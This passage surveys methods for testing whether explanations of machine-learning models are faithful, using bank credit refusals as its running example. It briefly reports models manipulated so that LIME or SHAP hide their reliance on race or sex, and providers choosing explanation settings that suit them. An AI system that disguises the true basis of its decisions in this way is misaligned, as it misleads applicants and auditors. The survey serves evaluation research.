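| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each weight in the top row exactly equals the drop in the score when the auditor deletes that feature alone. These weights still come last on the other two measures.

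According to Shanklin and colleagues, such clashes occur because each measure depends on three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments. Infidelity, for example, uses random changes, calculates the squared difference between the predicted and actual change in the model's output for each one, and takes the mean. Comprehensiveness uses a single changed input, with the selected features removed, and measures how far the model's score falls. These choices determine what the explanation is assumed to mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form and found that they fell into three families.

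| Family | What the explanation is taken to claim | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; correlation between summed contributions and falls in the score |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness; deleting or perturbing the top-ranked features |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features support the score, or changing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency; restoring the top-ranked features; perturbing the rest |

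They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that nobody can check a statement's accuracy without knowing what it claims. "The reason was your bankruptcy" could mean that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on it. The general requirement to be faithful doesn't settle which meaning applies, so the explanation's use has to. Shanklin and colleagues would justify the choice by the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose, as they did for credit notices.

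Other researchers see these disagreements as a sign that the measures don't work well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and a method that ranked first on one often ranked last on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues, who doubted that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal", at least for neural networks that work on graphs.

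The bankruptcy example proves that measurement error can't explain every clash, because its probabilities are exact and more samples or better software would change nothing. Shanklin and colleagues are therefore right about some clashes, but their survey of measures is weaker evidence than it looks. They conclude that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy, the model's scores on different inputs. However, their framework covers only measures that use those scores, so it would have excluded a measure with a different standard, such as whether the model's internal computation uses the named features. They do limit their conclusion to the explanations and measures they considered.

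Letting an explanation's use decide which test matters also gives providers some room to cheat. A bank could run both tests on its letters and then say it had only ever claimed that the reasons in them were sufficient for the decision. It should have to state what it claims for its explanations before anyone tests them.

The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a toolkit for testing explanations, warn that results can depend heavily on the chosen software settings, including how the test perturbs inputs, how it rescales the attributions and whether it ignores their signs. They recommend testing a random explanation as well. If it scores as well as the bank's explanation, either the bank's explanation is poor or the test can't distinguish good explanations from random ones.

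### Inputs the model never saw

All these measures have the same weakness as the deletion test for images discussed earlier. The output may change just because the damaged input is unlike the data the model was trained on.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered the same way, and these classified 63.53% correctly. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

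Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the explanation method found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. They tested five shares, from 10% to 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each. Gradients, integrated gradients and another common method did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an explanation did much better.

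A test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, an explanation that ranked the features in exactly the wrong order looked fairly good, because accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly showed that the explanation was bad.

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that produced the explanations. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge it in part. ROAR can help a bank choose an explanation method, but it can't establish whether one applicant's letter accurately describes the model that refused her. If two features carry the same information and one is removed, the retrained model can also use the other instead.

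Later work found two ways in which ROAR itself can mislead. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, pointed out that the shape of the deleted region can give away the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR greys out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The new network can then get every answer right by looking for the grey patch, and the good explanation gets a terrible result. Rong and colleagues split the information that remains in a damaged image $x'$ about the class $C$ into parts, where $M$ is the shape of the deleted region:

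$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

Each $I$ measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The test should measure only the first term after the equals sign, which is the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the shape. The last term cancels the effect of the shape if nobody can work out the shape from the damaged image, but a flat grey patch makes the shape easy to work out.

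Their alternative, ROAD, fills the gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise, so that the shape is hard to see. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%. Once the shape was harder to see, the rankings of methods became much more consistent between tests that delete the most important pixels first and tests that delete the least important first. Those two orders resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so this result supports the view that some clashes are measurement error. However, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this way of filling gaps only works for images.

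The other problem concerns features that count against an answer. Suppose 30 of 100 dog photographs and 10 of 100 cat photographs include a collar. A collar is evidence for "dog", so ROAR deletes collars from the dog photographs but leaves them in the cat photographs, where they count against the answer. Every photograph with a collar then shows a cat. The new network can use this clue, and its high accuracy makes the explanation look bad even though the explanation was right about collars.

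Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, proved that this kind of leak can occur and argued that it helps explain why popular methods did so badly under ROAR. They prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, delete the rest and adapt the existing network instead of training a new one. Their fastest version retrains only the final layer and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They reproduced the poor results under ROAR on three small image data sets, but integrated gradients consistently came first when they kept the top pixels.

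They take this as support for their test, since theory suggested that integrated gradients should win. That reasoning is a little circular, because the test is meant to find out which method is best. The test also fills deleted pixels with the same reference values that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. Keeping the top pixels is closer to testing sufficiency, while ROAR is closer to testing comprehensiveness, so the results may again differ partly because the two tests check different claims an explanation could make.

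Integrated gradients did no better than random on one larger network, possibly because contributions can cancel. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features a contribution of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

Other replies include *F-Fidelity* (2024), which also uses brief extra training to get the model used to damaged inputs, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), which generates a replacement for the deleted content and compares the result with deleting the same amount at random. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) suggests correcting the model's probabilities because they are often badly wrong on perturbed inputs, which biases explanations computed from them.

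The same problem affects loan applications. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compares ways of generating perturbations, using two artificial features with a correlation of 0.95. If income and savings were that closely correlated, the gap between them would rarely be large. An applicant one standard deviation above average on income and one below on savings would be more than six standard deviations from the usual gap, so the model's training data would almost certainly include no one like her. An auditor who changes only income will often create such applicants.

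One of the generators in that comparison preserves the correlation, so its applicants look realistic. But the auditor then can't tell whether income or savings moved the score, as with income and postcode earlier, and has to make the applicants somewhat less realistic to separate the two. Less realistic applicants are fine for testing a claim about what the model would do with a particular application, since the model's output on a strange application is still its output. They are more of a problem if the auditor wants to know what the model relies on for ordinary applicants.

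### Whether the explanation stays the same

Stability tests don't need a prediction about the output. The auditor changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the explanation stays the same. Yeh and colleagues define the maximum sensitivity of an explanation method $\Phi$ as the largest change in the explanation among all inputs $y$ within a small distance $r$ of the original:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \leq r} \bigl\|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\bigr\|$$

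A bank could get a perfect sensitivity score of zero by giving everyone the same explanation. Yeh and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous and say that sensitivity shouldn't be reduced at the expense of fidelity. In most of their experiments, averaging explanations over nearby inputs improved both sensitivity and fidelity.

A change in the explanation may also be correct. If the bank's model switches from refusal to approval at an income of £45,000, applicants with £44,900 and £45,100 look nearly identical to us but get different decisions. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes this objection to tests that define similar inputs by appearance or numerical distance, and proposes comparing inputs that produce similar outputs.

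When an explanation is repeated for the same input, any change must come from the method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) ran this test on LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method. SHAP was perfectly stable on two data sets because its calculation involved almost no randomness there. The stability estimates changed little with the number of runs, so the test takes little computation, although five runs were slightly too few on one data set.

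An explanation method that was stable on someone else's model may be less stable on a provider's own. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured stability across several data sets with two types of classifier. LIME's stability scores on the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the paper's own causal method. A bank that replaces its model should therefore test its explanations again.

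*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of dividing numerical features into different ranges, another change that might seem harmless. Its main experiments covered 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations. The contributions LIME assigned to features changed, but the fit between its linear formula and the model stayed almost constant. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that the explanation would stay the same under a different routine choice about how to prepare the data.

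### When several methods agree

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that it is a good sign when several explanation methods, such as LIME, SHAP and a gradient method, give the same main reason for an output, but that all of them can still be wrong. Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to be robust by itself first, meaning that it gives consistent explanations in relevantly similar cases. Robustness isn't enough either, because a method can be consistently wrong.

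Agreement between two explanation methods is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method finds the correct main reason for 70% of applicants and otherwise picks one of nine wrong reasons at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on about half of the applicants, and the shared reason is correct 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every applicant, but the shared reason is correct only 70% of the time.

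LIME and Kernel SHAP are probably less independent than their different names suggest. Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with particular weights, so strange inputs can mislead both in the same way. Disagreement between methods is weak evidence of error, because two correct attributions can differ if they use different reference profiles. An auditor who can query the model will usually learn more by testing whether it behaves as each explanation implies than by counting how many methods support that explanation.

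### A test on alerts about cyberattacks

Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, applied three such tests to a system that reads messages between machines in industrial networks, such as those that control power grids. Each message becomes a short string of six items, including a code for the requested operation, the length of the message and the time since the previous one. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, labels the message normal or critical. In a separate step, it copies out the items that support the label and proposes one edit that should reverse it. The copied items and proposed edit are therefore self-explanations, but Kong and colleagues could test them like any other explanations by rerunning the classifier.

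| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cited items | The label survived in 95.64% of cases |
| Delete the cited items | The label flipped in 73.15% of cases |
| Make the proposed edit | The label flipped in 23.43% of cases |

Deleting the cited items flipped 95.27% of critical labels but only 44.19% of normal ones. A likely reason is that a normal message contains several ordinary items, any of which can support the label, much as either the bankruptcy or the court judgment could support a refusal. The flips of critical labels are good evidence that those labels depended on the cited items. The flips of normal labels are harder to interpret because the classifier was instructed to treat malformed operation codes as critical, so it may have changed a label only because the deletion left the message incomplete.

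The proposed edits did worst, even though they were the most specific claims. Operators would usually have been misled if they read that a different operation code would have made the message normal. Kong and colleagues treat the edits as a diagnostic rather than a main goal, which is reasonable if operators know that most of the edits fail.

The high sufficiency result needs to be compared with the result for randomly chosen items. A message has only six items, so citing two or three keeps a large part of it, and a random selection might often preserve the label too. Kong and colleagues report no such control. At their prices, rerunning the classifier on a random selection would have cost less than a fifth of a cent per message.

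## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

A perturbation test can show that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour badly, but an auditor can rarely learn from it what the right explanation would have been. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a case whose right explanation they already know. They might write the model's formula themselves, as with the bank's linear score, generate the data so that they know which features affect the outcome, or pick a task small enough for a computer to work out every possible consequence. They then run the explanation mechanism as usual and compare its output with the known explanation.

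If researchers write the model themselves, a mechanism whose explanation doesn't match the model's formula is wrong about the model. If they write only the rule that generates the data and then train a model on that data, the model may learn something other than the rule. In that case, a mechanism that accurately describes what the model learned would fail the test.

### Scrambling the model

The best-known early test requires knowing only that the correct explanation should change if the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they recomputed the saliency map and measured how much it still resembled the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than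 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, produced almost the same picture no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled, and so did a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for "bird", so anyone judging the maps by eye could easily have approved them.

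For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird stayed visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers, but the signs of the contributions changed. When the comparison included signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that does not modify the gradients was sensitive to scrambling.

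Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticised the test that compares maps from trained and untrained networks more than the methods that failed it. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks may respond to it, and similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model. They instead designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known in advance. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a certain group determined the label. The maps for untrained networks highlighted both objects, while those for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, with both plain gradients and guided backpropagation. The examples are few and were judged partly by eye, but they are enough to disprove the claim that guided backpropagation never depends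 on the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two reasons not to rank methods by this test. The usual similarity score is lowest for unrelated maps, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent result. Scrambling also leaves part of the model unchanged. If the lower layers already ignore the surface of a lake, the scrambled layers above them never receive information about it, and a correct explanation should give it no importance before or after scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry the signal around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes often stayed close to the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too. When the researchers instead tested methods by covering parts of the image,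 guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients.

The check is still useful as a minimum requirement, though software that picked reasons at random would pass it. If a bank scrambled its scoring model and every letter still gave low income as the reason, the letters would not be explaining the model.

### Writing the formula first

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) tested explanations against a full set of known numerical contributions. Their models are sums of separate functions, each using one feature or a small group, so the true contribution of each part can be read directly from the model. They generated 2,000 such formulas at random and also trained models of this form on real data. They measured error by the angle between the true contributions and those given by the explanation, on a scale where 0 means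 the same direction, 1 means unrelated and 2 means opposite.

| Data | Type of model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Smooth curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Neural networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Home credit applications | Smooth curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
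| Home credit applications | Neural networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |

Partial dependence sets one feature to a chosen value across the data and averages the model's outputs. MAPLE resembles LIME but uses decision trees to decide which cases count as nearby. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features.

On the credit data, LIME's explanations of one model were almost unrelated to the truth, which should worry any lender that uses LIME with default settings. SHAP's near-perfect results are less impressive than they look. If a model is a sum of separate functions and the software fills in unknown features independently, Shapley values equal the true contributions minus their averages. The benchmark adjusts for those averages, so its right answer is the one SHAP computes by design. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse, but SHAPR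 measures something different, since it can credit a feature for what it reveals about others. The benchmark also adds up the contributions of interacting features before comparing them, so it doesn't test how a method splits joint effects, which was the difficulty with the Wells Fargo notices.

Even SHAP's errors grew on the random formulas as the number of features and interactions rose. SHAP could explain 91% of the formulas, compared with 39% for LIME, which often failed because it evaluated formulas at inputs where they had no valid value. In the benchmark, a mechanism's contributions could also add up to nearly the right output when the individual contributions were wrong, so a good score on the measure of fit that LIME can report doesn't guarantee that the individual contributions are right.

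In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested the assumption, built into many popular methods, that features are independent of one another. Loan amounts and monthly repayments, for example, are not. They generated two data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each, one with independent features and one with correlations like those in credit data, which were mostly weak, with a median size of about 0.20. In both data sets the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance in advance from the weights.

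They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each data set. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy the model loses. They repeated the process 500 times and compared the top ten features with the true order, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

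Every method scored close to 1 when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the median score usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. For comparison, a ranking that puts the most important of ten features last and keeps the others in order scores 0.45. In many runs, a feature from the true top three dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect rose into the top ten.

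This is a large distortion for such mild correlations, but the explanation methods may not have caused all of it. The true order describes the rule behind the data. A random forest trained on correlated features may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the one that matters, and an accurate explanation of that forest would then disagree with the rule. Comparing each explanation with the model it describes would separate the two sources of error. Either error misleads a bank that wants to know what drives defaults, but an applicant who wants to know why the model refused her is misled only if the explanation is wrong about the model.

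Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and explaining the groups, which fits the disclosure list's entry on grouping. Versions of SHAP that allow for dependence between features need either the features' full joint distribution or a map of their causes, which few projects have. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend looking beyond attributions, at how outputs change under planned "what if" variations of the inputs.

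### How an unrelated feature receives importance

When features are correlated, one that has nothing to do with the outcome can still be essential to a good model, and nearly every popular explanation method will then give it importance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) explain this with a two-feature model in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

Suppose a bank wants to estimate what applicants earn but sees only their pay after pension saving and the amount saved. Pension saving is unrelated to earnings. The best model adds the two figures and is always right. The contributions in the table are Shapley values, in thousands of pounds, with the average applicant as the reference.

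| Applicant | True earnings | Pension saving | Pay after saving | Model's estimate | Contribution of pay | Contribution of saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | −5 | −5 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 | −15 | +5 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | +15 | −5 |
| D | 60 | 10 | 50 | 60 | +5 | +5 |

Knowing only that someone saves 10 doesn't help the bank, because half of the people who save 10 earn 40 and half earn 60. Yet saving gets as much credit as pay for applicant D, because the model has to use the savings figure to remove the effect of saving on pay. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, which makes age look important.

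One proposed requirement is that an explanation method should give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. SHAP, LIME, gradients, integrated gradients, counterfactuals, partial dependence and permutation importance all fail it, because they can give importance to suppressors, which improve a model's predictions without being associated with the outcome themselves. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for what common methods report on a two-feature problem with a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same weakness in simulations, but noted that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice. Scores based on deleting features don't expose the problem, because removing a suppressor does make the model worse.

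Whether D's +5 for saving is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. If an auditor changes saving from 10 to 5 on D's form and leaves pay at 50, the estimate falls by 5, as the attribution implies, so the explanation is faithful. But if D actually saved 5 less, her pay after saving would rise to 55 and the estimate would stay at 60. She would be wrong to read the explanation as advice, and the bank would be wrong to conclude that savers earn more.

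Haufe and colleagues favour methods that relate each feature to the model's output separately. In the table the average estimate is 50 for savers and non-savers alike, so such a method would give saving no importance. That answers the question about earnings, but it hides the fact that the model uses the entry. If the entry were the applicant's sex, a regulator would want to know both that the model uses it and whether it does so to remove the influence of sex from another feature, and one number can't convey both.

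### Language models that explain another system

Planted answers have become more useful as providers start to use language models to explain other systems. The language model may write a convincing reason from general knowledge without having learned anything about the system in question. (Language models that explain their own answers raise separate problems.)

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether language models have enough knowledge of a task to explain decisions in it. The tests use seven small environments in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions, including a slippery grid with holes, a river-crossing puzzle, a stock-trading task and the control of a dam. Each environment has a formal description of every state and of the probability that an action leads from one state to another. From this description,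 model checking software calculates the exact chance of success from every reachable state and so determines the best action in each.

They then asked the language models questions whose answers an explanation would rely on, such as how likely success was from a given state, which action was worst, and whether a set of states included a dead end, from which success is impossible. A program compared the replies with the exact results. They used up to 20 cases per question type, favouring those likely to be hard, such as states in which only one of many actions is best.

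| Language model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Scores varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing, a famous puzzle that it may have seen in training, but 0.59 on scheduling jobs in a workshop. On the hard scheduling cases it named the best action 25% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would. Across all environments, the hardest types of question were spotting dead ends and naming the worst action, with average scores of about 0.6. These weaknesses matter in a system meant to explain why an agent avoided something.

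Using hard cases had a modest effect. It lowered the score in 34% of comparisons with randomly chosen cases, raised it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. The effect was largest for Gemma 3 1B, which on ordinary cases scored about the same as random answers.

Gross and Spieker graded short structured answers about the environment, not written explanations of a particular agent's choices. A language model that can't identify the best action can hardly explain why an agent chose it. But one that can identify it could still give a false reason for the choice, especially if the agent made a mistake. Gross and Spieker argue that the scores indicate how far to trust the same language models in settings where no exact answers exist. A low score is a reasonable warning against trusting a model in those settings, but a high score on small puzzles is much weaker evidence that a model can be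 trusted to explain decisions in a power plant.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), that checks claims about the particular system instead. A language model runs tools such as SHAP and drafts an explanation, as in earlier systems. FAX then splits the draft into separate claims and treats each as a hypothesis. If the draft says that an agent in a game made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove everything related to iron from the situation and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops the claim. FAX keeps claims that survive a test and drops or hedges those it can't settle, using up to three tool calls per claim.

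Kim and colleagues ran such a test in Crafter, a survival game, with three agents they had trained to pursue different goals. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain a given agent's behavior. To score an explanation, the researchers had another language model derive five predictions from it, each stating what the agent would do in an edited situation. They then ran the agent to see which predictions were right.

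| Method | Correct predictions, 41 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 |
| Language model with no tools | 0.14 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 |
| The same, but it reviews its own draft | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

The self-review row is the most informative comparison. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped, so the gain didn't come from extra rewriting. Judges scored every version written by a language model at 0.96 or higher for fluency, so fluency was no guide to accuracy.

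FAX's explanations still led to wrong predictions more often than right ones. The comparison is also somewhat biased in FAX's favour, because the scoring edits situations and reruns the agent, much as FAX does when it checks its draft. The researchers did not try giving another method the same number of extra queries without aiming them at specific claims, and no people took part. FAX used about 38,700 tokens, or pieces of text, per question, compared with 14,900 without checking. The extra computation seems worthwhile for a credit refusal that someone might challenge in court.

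An auditor who tests explanations on a well-known data set may end up measuring general knowledge. On ordinary tables of data, including German credit applications, a language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, where random guessing would score 0.5. The language model could predict the classifiers' outputs from general knowledge, for example that people with more previous convictions usually get higher risk scores. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each data set and retrained the classifiers. The language model's score fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text and 0.60 according to its table, while FAX scored 0.71.

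### Right about the model, wrong about the world

An explanation can pass every check against the model and still be wrong about what the model describes. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (Iyer, 2026) measured how far such an explanation can be from the truth. Shops use forecasts that come with a built-in explanation, such as "100 units would sell anyway, and the promotion will add 40". The software gets the 40 by forecasting again with no promotion planned and subtracting the result from the original forecast, so the explanation is faithful to the model almost by definition.

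Iyer simulated sales for 18 stores and 20 products over 260 weeks, with known effects, such as a promotion raising sales by 40%. In one version of the simulation, merchants planned promotions at random. In the other, they preferred weeks in which demand was already high, as real merchants do. Iyer then trained LightGBM, a popular tool based on decision trees, and a neural network that tracks each product's state from week to week, which the paper calls a world model.

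With random promotions, the network's estimate of the added sales was close to the truth, at 1.14 times the real figure in one run. When promotions followed demand, its estimates were 1.33 to 1.40 times the real figure. LightGBM also overstated the added sales, by a factor of 1.26. These errors arise because a model without data on demand attributes some of the sales caused by high demand to the promotion. Suppose high demand alone would have raised sales from 100 to 110, and a promotion then adds 40%, for a total of 154. The promotion added 44, but the model compares 154 with the usual 100 and attributes 54 to the promotion.

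The network still passed the checks that its numbers add up, that different training runs agree, that lower prices raise the forecast, and that its explanations match actual sales and LightGBM's explanations. These checks could not have found the error, because the data were misleading and both models had learned from them.

The network was further off on permanent price changes. In the generated world, a permanent price rise of 10% lowers sales by about 5%, while temporary cuts have a much stronger effect. The network was trained mostly on temporary cuts and treated permanent changes the same way, so it predicted that the 10% rise would lower sales by 20% to 27%. On the logarithmic scale in the paper, that is 4.7 to 6.5 times the true response. Only a comparison with the measured effect of such price changes revealed this error.

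How much this matters depends on how the merchant uses the explanation. Using the network's figures to choose the best half of the planned promotions captured over 99% of the possible gain, because the figures ranked the weeks correctly. But stock orders based on the same figures would have been off by 44% to 48% of the true effect.

Iyer also deliberately broke some models. Those trained on shuffled prices couldn't learn the effect of a price cut, so they attributed it to promotions and overestimated the effect of promotions by a factor of about two or more. They passed the comparison with actual sales but failed the check on whether lower prices raise the forecast. The 2018 check, which scrambles the weights, failed some good models and passed some broken ones. Even with every weight random, the network ranked the promotions much as before, because its design allows an effect only when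 a promotion is planned.

The true effect is hard to establish in real data. Iyer looked for it in old records from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, by comparing stores whose prices had changed with similar stores whose prices had not. The estimated response over eight weeks was −0.33, but the same calculation for dates when nothing had happened gave −0.26, so the records are too noisy to show which forecasts were right about the true effect.

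A refused loan applicant most needs an explanation that describes the model accurately. If the model has learned a false connection between postcodes and default, an explanation that shows her postcode counted against her gives her a reason to challenge the model.

### Scoring explanations without a planted answer

All these tests use made-up cases, and real models may be harder or different. Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks can't cover every realistic situation and value them mainly for producing counterexamples. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise say theirs can expose a bad method but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models.

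Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, raise a deeper objection, that the benchmarks' right answers can themselves be wrong or too coarse. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons.) Some benchmarks take a linear model's weights as the right explanation for every input. In the bank's linear score, credit history has a weight of 3 and income a weight of 1, so credit history would be the main reason for everyone. Yet income was the main reason for the earlier applicant when the reference profile had an income of 50. Many benchmarks also compare only the order or the signs of the features. A model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then has the same right answer as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the two behave differently. Image tests often treat the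 region where people see the object as the right answer, whether or not the model used it.

These are good arguments against using one fixed answer for every applicant or every model. They are weaker against Carmichael and Scheirer's benchmark, which calculates the true contributions separately for each input and compares their relative sizes as well as their order.

AXE, the alternative from Rawal and colleagues, needs only a set of real cases with the model's outputs, not a known right explanation or altered inputs. Suppose a letter tells an applicant that her income was the main reason she was refused. AXE finds the other applicants whose incomes are closest to hers, ignoring everything else about them, and checks the model's decisions. If the model refused most of them, income alone was enough to predict her refusal, and the explanation gets credit. If the letter names three features,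 AXE uses applicants who are similar on those three. The score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction matches the model's decision. An auditor could calculate it from a bank's records without being allowed to query the model.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, a method for scoring explanations, on ten models for credit and criminal justice data. The models relied on race or sex but had been manipulated so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the true explanation above the misleading one for all ten. Of two other scores based on altering inputs, the one that alters the features the explanation calls important failed on three of the ten models, and the one that alters the remaining features failed on seven.

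This is strong evidence that AXE can catch one kind of deception, but the researchers could tell which explanation was true only because they knew how the models worked. AXE ignores whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, so a letter that got this wrong would score as well as a correct one. It also gives higher scores to explanations that name features that predict the decision, which are not always the ones the model used, as with income and postcode earlier. Each manipulated model relied on a single protected feature, so the experiment is little evidence of how well AXE works when features are close substitutes.

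## Ways to verify explanations when the model is secret

Most of the tests so far require either query access to the model or a large collection of its decisions. A refused applicant usually has neither. The bank keeps its model secret, chooses the explanation method and benefits if its letters are hard to challenge.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a decision after it is made, are undermined when the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests. When a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most helpful explanation, but a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination want different things. The applicant may also deal with the bank only once, so the bank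 has no long-term trust to lose by sending her a poor explanation.

### How much choice the provider has

Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction by one model, which estimated whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the largest share to capital gains. Other choices also changed the explanations:

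- **The counterfactual.** On German credit data, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each applicant.
- **The model.** Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that was about as accurate.
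- **The reference data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of with her own group moved almost the whole contribution from one feature to the other.

A bank could defend any of these choices, so it can pick the one whose explanations suit it best. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make standard tools produce misleading explanations.

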